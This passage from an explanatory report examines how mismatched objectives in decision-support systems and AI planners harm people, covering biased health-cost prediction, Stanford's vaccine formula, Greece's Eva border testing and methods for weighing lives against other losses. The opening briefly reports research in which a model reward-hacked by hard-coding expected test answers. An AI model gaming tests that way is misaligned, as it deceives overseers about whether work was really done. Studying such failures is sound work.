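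The forum post *research note on negated reward hacking* reports another experiment, in which an open Qwen model learned to cheat by writing the expected test answers directly into its code but showed no broad misalignment afterwards. The experiment had only a few runs, and the post calls the results suggestive. Together, the two experiments suggest that a flawed reward can affect a model's wider behaviour, but that the effect may be narrow and may not occur in every model.

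None of this training involved epidemics. Researchers could run a direct test by training two copies of a language model on the same simulated outbreaks, using a reward that counts all deaths for one copy and only hospital deaths for the other. They could then ask both for advice on something neither had practised, such as whether to allow visits to nursing homes.

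## How mismatched objectives reach people through decision-support systems

The lockdown planners in the earlier experiments affected only simulated towns. Most of the evidence that mismatched objectives harm real people comes from simpler software that scores or ranks people while staff make the final decision. The mismatch often starts when developers choose to predict a number because existing records already contain it. The software ranks people by that number, and busy staff work down the list. The people harmed are often those whom the records describe least accurately, so the usual checks on the software don't reveal the harm.

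### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

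The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict the cost of their care the next year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked primary-care doctors to consider everyone else above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared these scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

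The software predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, the next year's care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so a developer who checked the cost predictions for racial bias would have found very little. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Possible reasons given in the study include difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently. Spending measures the care people receive, so patients who need care but don't get it look healthier than they are.

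Black patients also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Some of them may have received expensive care only after their illnesses had become severe. If so, software that flags patients with high costs would tend to identify them late, when the programme could do less for them.

Cost was still a reasonable target. The programme exists partly to save money, sicker patients cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to compare ten of the most widely used algorithms. To find out how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors in the same way but with different targets, and tested them on a held-out third of the data.

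| What the software learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also reduced the share of costs in that group by about a quarter, so the new target would work less well for a hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients. The hospital can use the data to measure this trade-off, but it has to decide whether the programme is for sick people or expensive ones.

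The study's headline estimate, which is larger, is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers got this number by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The calculation uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance, so it is a better measure of the size of the gap than of what a corrected product would achieve.

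The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

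The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because it depends on what doctors have diagnosed. A person who rarely sees a doctor may have several undiagnosed conditions, so a health target could still underestimate the needs of some patients whom the cost target missed.

### Doctors who could have corrected the score

A hospital might reply that the software only made suggestions and doctors could use their own judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much difference the doctors' judgement made by comparing the patients who joined the programme with simulated groups of the same size.

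| How patients joined the programme | Black patients | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Choice of the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |

The patients who joined differed only slightly from the simulated patients picked at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share of Black patients by 8.6 percentage points over random choice. The real process raised it by 0.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The patients who joined were also no sicker, as a group, than those picked at random.

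This looks like deference to the software, but the study didn't observe how the doctors made their decisions. Enrolment also depended on factors such as the patient's practice and whether they had continuous insurance. Some doctors may have recommended people who seemed likely to take part. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving doctors the same patient files with and without the scores.

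Even a sceptical doctor would have had trouble noticing the bias, because it appears when someone compares thousands of patients with similar scores, and doctors usually consider one patient at a time. The software also affected which patients doctors considered. It didn't prompt them about anyone below the 55th percentile, so human review could do little for those patients.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

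In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which of its staff would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that the formula selected only seven of more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training). Many residents regularly treated COVID-19 patients, while some of the senior staff ahead of them had been working from home.

The formula gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). According to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*, some points were for age, with priority for people aged 65 and over or 25 and under, and others depended on state guidelines and on how common COVID-19 was in the employee's job or department.

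Residents scored poorly on age because most of them fall between those two groups. They may also have scored poorly on location. Talking Points Memo's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* quotes an email in which a chief resident wrote that residents had no assigned "location" to enter into the calculation. Residents rotate between units, so one could work on several COVID-19 wards in a row without being assigned to any of them in the hospital's records. If the chief resident was right, giving location more weight would not have helped residents, because they had no location value to multiply.

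*3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* (Ross and Brodwin, 2020) explains that people wrote the formula's rules and the software followed them. The formula did not involve machine learning, and the software had no opportunity to search for loopholes like those in the lockdown simulator. Sorting a list by a flawed score and taking the top 5,000 was enough to exclude almost all the residents.

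The size of the first shipment made the problem worse. Mary Leonard, who chaired the paediatrics department, wrote that the formula had put most residents and fellows in line for the first 10,000 doses. Stanford's leaders had not realised that almost none of them would get one of the first 5,000. Someone who looked only at the residents' average position might have thought the ranking was tolerable.

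Accounts differ on how the list became final. Niraj Sehgal, Stanford Health Care's chief medical officer, told The Stanford Daily that the lists were meant for review, but that they "became published and interpreted as final". By his account, nobody chose to turn the draft ranking into a decision. The chief residents wrote that the leadership had known about the error since Tuesday, a few days before vaccinations began. Sehgal declined to comment on that claim. If the residents are right, people with the authority to stop the list knew about the problem and let it go ahead.

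Better data alone would probably not have fixed the formula. Ross and Brodwin report that it seemed to aim at preventing deaths rather than infections, and that it apparently ignored how much contact each person had with the virus. They give the example of a 68-year-old clinician who normally works in the hospital but now sees patients remotely, and whose actual risk is therefore low even though their theoretical risk is high.

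Even accurate exposure data might not have put the residents first. Suppose that a 68-year-old who catches the virus is 50 times as likely to die as a 30-year-old who does (an invented figure). A formula that only minimised staff deaths would then rank a 30-year-old resident above a 68-year-old colleague only if the resident was more than 50 times as likely to catch the virus. Much of the case for vaccinating residents rests on other concerns. A resident who is ill cannot treat patients, and one who is infectious may give them the virus. It also seems unfair for a hospital to ask people to take a risk and then protect others first, and Stanford had asked its residents that same week to volunteer for shifts in intensive care. An objective that counts only staff deaths omits these concerns, so the formula probably had a value problem as well as a factual one.

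Stanford abandoned the formula and asked department heads to list the people at highest risk. By the following Monday, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine. The University of California, San Francisco, had used a committee that included doctors, administrators and ethics experts. It gave everyone who worked in the highest-risk areas, including janitors, the same priority. Just over half of the first 896 employees vaccinated there were nurses and medical residents. A committee can also overlook a group, but this one started by considering who worked near infected patients.

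Stanford's mistake came to light within days because the people it harmed worked together, knew how many of them were on the list, and could protest to the people responsible. By contrast, a patient in Obermeyer and colleagues' study who never heard from the care programme had no way of knowing that a healthier person had received a place.

### Testing travellers at the Greek border

Greece's border-testing system, Eva, had an objective that fitted its task much better. In the summer of 2020, Greece wanted to admit tourists but could test only a fraction of them. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from 6 August to 1 November.

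Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived, giving their age group, gender and place of origin. Eva grouped them by country or region and used about two weeks of its own test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It gave most of the tests to the groups with the highest estimates. It also tested some people from groups with little data, because infections could rise quickly in a place that had seemed safe. Travellers who took a test had to isolate for a day or two until the results arrived.

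*Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, defines Eva's objective as the sum of T × R over every day, entry point and type of traveller. T is the number of tests given to that type, and R is the probability that such a traveller is infected. If four in 1,000 travellers from one region are infected and one in 1,000 from another, 100 tests should find 0.4 infections on average in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The government set the number of tests available at each entry point, so Eva could only decide how to distribute them.

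To measure Eva's benefit, Bastani and colleagues reweighted its results to estimate how many infections other methods would have found with the same number of tests. For example, if Eva tested 40% of the travellers in a group and random testing would have tested 20%, each infection Eva found in that group counts as half an infection for random testing.

| How officials could have chosen travellers | Infections found in peak season, compared with Eva | Infections found in October, compared with Eva |
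|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 73% |
| By cases per person in the country of origin | 69% | 92% |
| By deaths per person in the country of origin | 73% | 89% |
| By share of tests that were positive in the country of origin | 80% | 87% |

At the height of the season, Eva found about 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. The advantage shrank in October, when fewer travellers arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, so it mattered less which ones were chosen.

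Eva did well partly because it measured infection among the travellers themselves. The other targeted methods relied on published national statistics, which were a poor proxy. Bastani and colleagues trained five models to predict from these statistics whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four of the models scored between 0.50 and 0.52. The fifth, which also allowed for fixed differences between countries, scored 0.62. The researchers suspect that people who went on holiday to Greece that summer were younger, wealthier and more willing to take risks than the people their home countries were testing.

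Eva's limited powers also helped, because it could not raise its score by delaying more travellers overall. It could still concentrate delays on people from particular places, and its objective had no term for how fairly it distributed them.

The objective also treated every infected traveller as equally important, although one on the way to visit a nursing home could do more harm than one who planned to camp alone. The study reported gains in infections found but did not measure how many illnesses or deaths this prevented in Greece. Eva's own designers produced the estimates, although they published their code and an anonymised version of the data.

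Eva's designers deliberately left some information out of the system. A traveller's occupation might have helped to predict infection, but the designers decided with lawyers, epidemiologists and officials that asking for it would be too invasive. They protected privacy, which was not part of Eva's objective, by limiting the data the system received, and accepted somewhat worse predictions as a result.

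The designers left a harder trade-off to officials, who decided when Greece should "grey-list" a country. Travellers from a grey-listed country needed a negative test before they set out, which reduced infected arrivals but also cut travel from the country by about 39%. Eva could in theory have calculated the best point at which to grey-list a country, but Bastani and colleagues found it difficult to get decision-makers to specify how much tourism they would give up to prevent an infection. The officials also wanted room to consider other factors, so Eva gave them estimates and recommendations.

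This division of work was sensible because almost everyone would agree that finding more infections with a fixed number of tests is better, but people disagree about how many infections a hotel worker's job is worth. Eva's estimates still influenced the decisions it did not make. Discussions about grey-listing a country typically began when its estimated infection rate rose above 0.5%, so a country just below that rate might not be discussed at all.

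### How a forecast influences decisions

Forecasts of hospital admissions or deaths can have a similar influence, because officials get numbers only for the outcomes that the forecasters chose to project. If the council hears that closing the schools would reduce next month's hospital admissions from 60 to 40, but can only guess what the children would lose, it may well base its decision on the admissions figures when the meeting is short.

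Forecasters also have to decide which number to emphasise. If their middle estimate is 50 admissions and a bad month could bring 80, a hospital that prepares for 50 will be short of beds about half the time. A council that acts on 80 may close businesses unnecessarily. The choice depends on a value judgement about which mistake is worse, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk. Publishing the whole range leaves more of the judgement to the council.

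A model's assumptions about behaviour can also bias decisions. *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024* (Bagaforo, Dupas and colleagues, 2026) covers 105 models from Belgium, where modellers directly supported national and regional decisions. Only about half of the models included changes in people's behaviour, whether voluntary or in response to rules. If a model assumes that people will carry on as normal while hospitals fill up, it will exaggerate how bad the epidemic would be without a lockdown, and therefore how much good a lockdown would do.

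The overall figure probably overstates the problem. Bagaforo and colleagues found that models were more likely to include behaviour when they were used to assess public measures or predict far ahead, which is when behaviour matters most. A model that predicts next week's admissions from last week's can often work without it.

The review covers models of how the virus spread, so it excluded studies that were only about psychological, social or economic effects. These were most of the papers it excluded. Researchers were therefore studying the pandemic's other harms in Belgium, but often separately from the models that projected infections. An official who wanted to weigh both would have had to combine the two kinds of research. The evidence would also arrive at different times, because a school closure can affect infections within weeks, while its effects on children's education may take years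 to measure.

Modellers have good reasons to leave out effects such as lost learning, despite the charge that doing so introduces hidden value judgements. Epidemiologists know how a virus spreads, but they have no special authority on what a month of school is worth. A poor estimate of lost learning might also mislead officials more than no estimate. Modelling only the epidemiology, as the British group SPI-M-O does, works if someone brings the missing information to the same meeting. Otherwise, officials will decide using mostly epidemiological evidence.

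The same defence is weaker for software that searches for the best measure. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) used a system called the AI Economist to choose how strict US states' restrictions should be and how much money the federal government should pay to citizens. They call their work "descriptive, not normative", meaning that it shows the results of certain objectives without endorsing them. But they also report that the system's rules improved "social welfare", which they define as a weighted combination of deaths and economic output. They tested many weights, so readers can see how the results change when lives or the economy matter more, but readers can't do the same for schooling because the definition leaves it out.

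### How far governments use AI planners

Trott and colleagues wrote in 2021 that real-world policymaking had not widely adopted machine learning. This still seems true of planners that choose public measures. *Empowering Epidemic Response* searched the medical database PubMed for research published between 2020 and July 2025 on reinforcement learning in epidemic control. It found 49 publications and kept 19. Of the 11 systems it discusses that allocate scarce resources or balance lives against livelihoods, it describes only Eva as deployed. Eva's use at the border had already ended when Trott and colleagues wrote their paper.

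This is suggestive but not conclusive. A health ministry could use a planner without publishing a paper about it, and the search would have missed anything that appeared after July 2025. Officials can also ask a general-purpose language model for advice, which would be hard to count. Still, the published evidence gives little reason to think that governments have handed lockdown decisions to planners like the one in PandemicSimulator. Forecasts, risk scores and priority lists, however, have already affected real decisions.

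Researchers have also developed planners for many other tasks. One system in the survey, by Bednarski and colleagues, moves ventilators between US states and assumes that each state starts with as many ventilators as it has intensive-care beds for COVID-19. A state with plenty of beds but too few ventilators would look better supplied than it was. Another, by Wang and colleagues, uses mobile-device data to work out who has contact with whom and gives protective equipment to a small set of people who account for as much of that contact as possible. If a city used it, a cleaner who worked on a crowded ward but left their phone in a locker might get no mask.

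## Choosing the weights when people disagree

When residents want different closures, as the pensioner and the parent of three do in the invented town, somebody has to decide whose weights the planner uses. Researchers have tried putting a price on every harm, inferring weights from past government decisions, asking the public, and leaving the choice open.

### Misaligned with whom?

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) treats misalignment as a property of a whole group of people and AI systems, and measures it separately for each area of life. The basic measure is the probability that two randomly chosen members of the group have incompatible goals. A pair counts for less if their goals conflict only partly, or if they don't care much about the matter.

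One of their examples involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. In grocery shopping their goals barely conflict, and misalignment is 0.09. In household goods the customer wants to avoid impulse buying while the software maximises the value of each checkout, and misalignment rises to 0.42. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that the same software can fit a customer's goals in one area and conflict with them in another.

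The measure is less informative about a planner that acts for everyone. Suppose 60 of the town's 100 residents want the schools open and 40 want them closed. Without the planner, the chance that two random residents disagree is 2 × 60 × 40 / (100 × 99), or about 0.485. Adding a planner that closes the schools raises the figure to 0.487, and adding one that keeps them open lowers it to 0.483. The basic formula counts the planner as one member among 101, although its choice affects every child in town. A more useful figure is the share of residents whose wishes the planner goes against. No plan brings this share to zero, since it is 60% if the planner closes the schools and 40% if it keeps them open.

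### Putting a price on health

Tildesley, Vassall and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal health and economic impact of non-pharmaceutical intervention measures*, converted illness into money for England. They measured illness in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health, and measured the cost of restrictions as lost GDP. Their model minimises this sum:

W × QALYs lost + GDP lost

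W is society's *willingness to pay*, the amount it would pay to save one QALY. The body that assesses new drugs for the National Health Service uses £20,000 to £30,000. Tildesley and colleagues tried values from £20,000 to £200,000, because a pandemic might justify a different figure.

One study simulated about 50,000 ways of handling the second half of 2020, with different background levels of restriction and up to two short lockdowns. On its restriction scale, 0 means nobody takes any precautions and 1 is roughly the situation in early April 2020. At £50,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), the best background level was 0.7 or 0.8, depending on which months of GDP data were used. It was lower at £20,000 and slightly higher at £200,000. Two early lockdowns were best at every price, so people who disagreed about the price could still have agreed on the lockdowns.

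The price placed on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) made a large difference to how worthwhile the restrictions looked. Raising them from 0 to 0.7 brought a net benefit of more than £150 billion at £50,000 per QALY and more than £400 billion at £100,000. The extra £50,000 per QALY adds about £250 billion, which implies that the restrictions saved about 5 million QALYs and cost about £100 billion in GDP. They would roughly break even at £20,000 per QALY. These estimates are rough, and they compare the restrictions with an epidemic in which nobody changes their behaviour, which is unlikely.

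The price also affected how fast England should have left its lockdown of January 2021. At the low end of the price range, with four million vaccinations a week, the best plan removed all restrictions by September and allowed a substantial wave of deaths. At higher prices, the best plan was a much more gradual exit with a lower peak in deaths.

Tildesley and colleagues point out several problems with choosing a price for a QALY. People often feel a special duty to rescue those in immediate danger, which would justify a higher price than the health service normally uses. Basing the price on what else the health budget could buy would give a lower one. Some valuations of a QALY may already include lost work, so adding lost GDP could count the same loss twice. GDP also leaves out lost education. Both illness and restrictions are likely to harm the most deprived people most.

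*Improving policy design and epidemic response* (Du, Zahn and colleagues, 2025) models how people decide whether to go to work during an outbreak. Staying at home cuts a poorer worker's spending by 85% and a richer worker's by 75%, while a medically vulnerable worker would pay three times as much as others to avoid infection. Poorer workers keep working early in the outbreak, and more of them catch the virus. To find the best daily cash payment for limiting infections, Du and colleagues use one weight for the whole population, based on an official US value for a case of COVID-19, and get $65 per person. A different weight would give a different payment, and no single weight reflects all four kinds of worker (poorer or richer, medically vulnerable or not).

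Defenders of pricing can reply that any reward formula that adds up different harms contains an exchange rate between them, even if nobody states it. Publishing the price at least lets people object to it. Tildesley and colleagues suggest that governments consider setting acceptable thresholds before the next pandemic. The defenders' reply is a good argument for openness, but a published price can still be wrong, and it doesn't settle who should bear the losses.

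### Inferring the weights from what governments did

Trott and colleagues needed weights for their AI Economist, the system that chose restrictions for US states and federal payments to citizens. They scored each state on a health index and an economic index. A fully open state gets 0 for health and 1 for the economy, and a fully closed one gets the reverse. A state's welfare is then

α × health + (1 − α) × economy

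where α is the priority it gives to health. To estimate α, they assumed that each state had been maximising this sum and had succeeded, and looked for the value that would make its actual results the best available.

Suppose a state scored 0.6 on health and 0.7 on the economy. The method draws a curve of achievable results, economy = (1 − health)^x, through this point and the two extremes, which gives x = ln 0.7 / ln 0.4, or about 0.39. At the state's point, a small gain in health lowers the economic score by about 0.68 times as much. If the state was content to stop there, it must have valued a point of health at about 0.68 points of the economy, so α is about 0.41.

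Inferring α from a state's results only works if the state got the results it wanted. A governor who locked down late because nobody knew how far the virus had spread would produce the same results as one who cared little about illness, and the method would assign both the same α. Trott and colleagues' own experiment gives a reason to doubt the assumption. Under the fitted weights, their trained decision rules achieved higher welfare than the real restrictions in 33 of the 51 jurisdictions (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.), so those jurisdictions had not reached the best results available in the simulator. The trained rules had the benefit of hindsight because the simulator used data from all of 2020. Real governors did not have that knowledge, so their results are a poor guide to their values.

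Even a correct estimate of a governor's priorities might not match the residents' priorities. Leaders may give extra weight to the supporters they most fear losing, as in Desierto and Koyama's model. *Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which reports a survey in Portugal, says it is unclear whether governments could understand and reflect society's preferences when they imposed lockdowns. A planner fitted to governments' choices would repeat any neglect of schoolchildren, and do so more consistently than the governments did.

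Trott and colleagues used the fitted weights mainly to compare their system with real governments, and they write that future users should specify their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards. That is sensible, because a mistake in the weights could be expensive. When they quadrupled the federal government's weight on health relative to the economy, average federal payments in the simulation rose from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion.

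### Asking the public

For *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020) surveyed 1,009 adults in the Netherlands on 22 April 2020. Each person made nine choices, each between two ways of relaxing the lockdown that were described only by their effects: deaths, lasting physical injuries, lasting mental injuries, children left behind at school, households with a lasting loss of income, a one-off tax, and pressure on health workers. This method, called a *discrete choice experiment*, estimates the weights from people's choices, so they don't have to say how many injuries equal a death, which most would find very hard.

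In the fitted model, 10,000 extra deaths lower an option's appeal by 0.572, and 100,000 extra physical injuries lower it by 0.588. One death therefore counts about as much as ten lasting injuries. Chorus and colleagues calculate that, to prevent one death, the average respondent would accept 18 children with a lasting educational disadvantage, or 77 households losing more than 15% of their income for over three years.

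Respondents disagreed a great deal, which the average does not show. A second model, which sorts respondents into three groups with different weights, fitted their choices significantly better. The figures below for each group come from this model's weights.

| Group | Share of sample | Children left behind at school per death prevented | Households with lasting income loss per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
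| Older people over-represented | 20% | No clear weight on deaths | No clear weight on deaths |
| Highly educated people over-represented | 29% | 12 | 54 |
| Remaining respondents | 51% | 61 | 149 |
| Average from the simpler model | 100% | 18 | 77 |

A planner that used the average would close schools too readily for the second group and not readily enough for the third. The first group cared most about avoiding the tax, which is surprising because older people were the most likely to die of the virus.

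Some respondents also had preferences that a plain weighted sum can't represent. Chorus and colleagues tested for a *taboo trade-off*, an extra dislike of any option that combines more deaths with lower taxes than the alternative. In this version of the model, two groups that made up about three quarters of the sample showed this dislike. They objected to the combination itself, apart from the weights they gave deaths and taxes separately, presumably because it looks like selling lives.

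Critics of such surveys often worry that people may choose differently when nothing is at stake. Chorus and colleagues told respondents, truthfully, that the results would go to senior officials. They also cite a Swiss study that compared a choice experiment on immigration with a real referendum and found that a well-designed experiment can be reliable. In their own survey, the trade-off between deaths and tax implies a value of about €2.3 million per death prevented, close to the €2.61 million that the Dutch road authority uses. This similarity offers some reassurance about the weight on deaths, but it doesn't test the weight on schooling.

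The choice of questions is harder to defend. *From polarity to plurality*, a study of opinion in England and Scotland, notes that preference surveys have to simplify the choices and so narrow the question. Chorus and colleagues' list has no item for visits to relatives or freedom of movement. An early draft separated deaths by age, but the team dropped the distinction because officials and analysts at the public health institute said it wasn't relevant to their decisions.

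The public did care about age. In a larger exercise, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021), in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, asked 30,000 Dutch people which of eight restrictions the government should lift between 20 May and 20 July 2020. Participants saw the likely effects of each option, including the burden on hospitals. Their choices implied that they valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among people over 70.

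Participants could also explain their advice, which revealed a concern that is hard to quantify. Many opposed lifting restrictions only for particular groups, because they wanted decisions to create "unity" and not "division". A planner that counted only illness and income might well recommend lifting restrictions this way, since it could let low-risk people return to work. About 80% of participants thought the exercise was a good way to involve citizens, though people who dislike such exercises may have been less likely to join.

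### Leaving the weights open

Wan, Zhang and Song (2020) write in *Multi-Objective Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infectious Disease Control* that properly choosing a weight is "not easy and sometimes unrealistic". Their software therefore solves the problem for many weights and shows officials the predicted infections and costs of each solution, with a range of uncertainty. The officials then choose among the solutions.

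The aim is to show the *Pareto front*, the set of options that cannot be improved on one goal without getting worse on another. Suppose one plan for the town leads to 200 hospital admissions and 30 lost school days, a second leads to 300 and 10, and a third leads to 320 and 20. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so the council can discard it without deciding what a school day is worth. The first two are on the front, and choosing between them requires a value judgement.

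Trying many weights can miss part of the front. Suppose one plan leads to 100 admissions and no lost school days, another leads to no admissions and 100 lost school days, and a compromise leads to 60 of each. Under any weights, at least one of the extreme plans scores better than the compromise. The compromise is still on the front, and a divided council might prefer it.

Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a method that can find such compromises. They simulated Belgium's exit from its first lockdown, from 4 May to the end of August 2020. Each week the software set the share of normal work, school and leisure contacts to allow. Its goals were to limit hospital admissions (or infections, in a second version) and the number of contacts people lost. A single neural network learned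 to aim for whatever combination of the two a user requested.

The learned rules beat nearly all of the 100 constant-restriction plans they were compared with, in some cases with over 20,000 fewer admissions for the same number of lost contacts. The plan at one end of the front put reducing hospital admissions first, and under it each person lost more than a thousand contacts over four months. An official who saw only that plan's admissions would not know about the lost contacts.

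A front shows only the goals its designers included. Reymond and colleagues use lost contacts as a proxy for social burden, so a contact lost at school counts the same as one lost in a bar. Adding separate goals for schooling, income and trust would help, but the number of options on the front can grow exponentially with the number of goals, and no council could read through thousands of plans.

Totals can also mislead because they count only what happens during the simulation. Some of the rules lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over, and most of the resulting wave fell after the simulation stopped at the end of August. Reymond and colleagues found other rules with similar totals that did not do this, and they recommend careful interpretation by experts. Officials would need to see how each plan unfolds over time as well as its final score.

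A Pareto front leaves the hard decision unmade, but it can reduce what people have to argue about, because people with very different weights can support an option that improves both health and income. In Du and colleagues' model, paying infected workers half the average wage, on top of their normal pay, to stay at home cut peak infections from 13.7% to 5.9% of the population. It also lowered the total daily cost from $13.00 to $11.30 per person, because healthy people felt safer going to work. The model assumes that everyone knows whether they are infected and nobody cheats, so real savings would probably be smaller.

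### Three public-health values in one vaccination model

The approaches so far mostly add up harms without asking how evenly they fall. Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling*, put two kinds of fairness into a model of vaccination in a city like Melbourne, with 4.4 million people under 70 and 605,000 aged 70 or over. They scored each plan on three values:

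- the total number of days people spend in hospital, whether from the disease or from vaccine side effects
- how equally the two age groups share the hospital days from the disease, per person
- how equally they share the hospital days from side effects, per person

They scaled each score from 0 to 1, combined them with weights, and searched for the best share of each age group to vaccinate. The table shows the results when nearly all the weight goes to one value. R₀ is the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune.

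| R₀ | Lowest total illness | Equal illness | Equal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | All older people, and enough younger people to prevent a large epidemic | All older people, and more younger people than that | About a third of younger people, all older people |
| 3.4 (similar to COVID-19 in 2022) | Everyone | Everyone | About a third of younger people, all older people |
| 9 | Everyone | Older people only | About a third of younger people, all older people |

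A vaccinated younger person is three times as likely as an older one to have a serious reaction, so vaccinating a third as many younger people equalises the harm from side effects per person. At an R₀ of 9, the plan for equal illness withholds vaccines from younger people to bring their level of illness closer to that of older people. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Zarebski and colleagues say that advocates of fairness in public health do not intend it.

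Less extreme weights cause less conflict than the table suggests. When side effects had no weight, giving the goal of equal illness up to 95% of the total weight did not change the amount of illness under the best plan. At an R₀ of 3.4, one of two plans was best for almost all the weights the team tried. People who disagree about weights can therefore agree on a plan, and a council could check for this before spending months debating the weights.

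Fairness in side effects was the exception. Once its weight passed about 0.1, the best plan left many younger people unvaccinated, and total illness rose. The scaling makes this weight larger than it looks. The model's parameters imply that side effects can be unequal by at most about 360 hospital days on the study's measure, while an epidemic without vaccination would cause tens of thousands. Scaling both from 0 to 1 counts those two extremes as equally bad. Someone who gave fairness in side effects a tenth of the weight might accept more illness than they realised.

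### What no set of weights can settle

Zarebski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out what individuals want and can't be used to judge whether coercion would be justified. Other weighted sums can also fail to protect rights, such as the right to visit a dying parent, because saving enough hospital beds can outweigh the visits, whatever value the formula gives them. Modellers can instead treat the right as a limit by discarding every plan that bans such visits and optimising among the rest.

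Treating a right as a limit is easy to program. Tildesley and colleagues set such a limit for hospitals, discarding any plan that led to more than 10,000 or 20,000 patients in hospital at once, no matter how well it scored. It is harder to decide which rights should be limits and whether to allow exceptions. If banning visits for a week would prevent a thousand deaths, many people who call visiting a right might accept the ban.

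Mühlbacher, Sadler and Jordan (2022), in *Population preferences for non-pharmaceutical interventions to control the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, instead ran a choice experiment in which people could trade individual rights against public health and the economy. Such a survey can estimate how much restriction people would accept for a given benefit. But if 70% of a town would give up visits in exchange for more hospital beds, that doesn't show that they are entitled to make that trade for the other 30%.

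Some people who bear the harm have no say in the weights. Chorus and colleagues surveyed only adults, so schoolchildren did not help decide how many children's lost education should count as much as one death. An online panel is also unlikely to reach many nursing-home residents with dementia. Parents and relatives can speak for these groups, but not always accurately, and parents who need to return to work have their own interest in reopening schools. Wider surveys would improve the weights, but averaging the answers could still let a large group impose a severe loss on a small one.

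Values can also change while a planner is in use. Chorus and colleagues describe an early phase of the Dutch epidemic in which most people agreed that saving lives and hospitals came before everything else. About six weeks into the lockdown, public debate turned to weighing lives against income and education. They ran their survey on a single day during that shift, so it can't show how far people's weights had moved. Respondents with an infected relative were less likely to belong to a group that put no clear weight on deaths. Only 58 people had such a relative, but if experience of the disease changes what people care about, a planner with April's weights might no longer reflect the same residents' values by July.

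A council could survey residents again each month and update the weights, but it would still have to decide which answers to trust. People who set a price on health before a pandemic, as Tildesley and colleagues suggest, can think calmly but have to imagine a lockdown. People surveyed during a lockdown know what it is like, but they may be frightened or exhausted.

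## Detecting a mismatch before a system is used

A council that has settled on its weights still has to check whether the software it is buying is consistent with them. Some checks need only the formula, while others need a simulator, the trained software, or an existing decision rule that people trust.

### Reading the formula

The easiest check is to list everyone the system will affect and what each of them could lose, then look for a term in the system's scoring formula that measures each loss. If a loss has no term, the system can cause it without lowering its score.

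It matters who lists the outcomes people care about, because the people a system affects, whom LaCroix calls stakeholders, seldom write its objective. Officials will include hospital care, but they may overlook visits to nursing homes unless a resident mentions them.

The second half of the audit turns the weights into trade-offs in everyday units, as with the exchange rate between lockdown days and hospital patients in PandemicSimulator's reward. Zhang, Suen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing vaccine site locations while considering travel inconvenience and public health outcomes*, provide a good formula to practise on. Their software picks six mass vaccination sites in Los Angeles County and assigns residents to them over six months. It minimises the sum of three terms:

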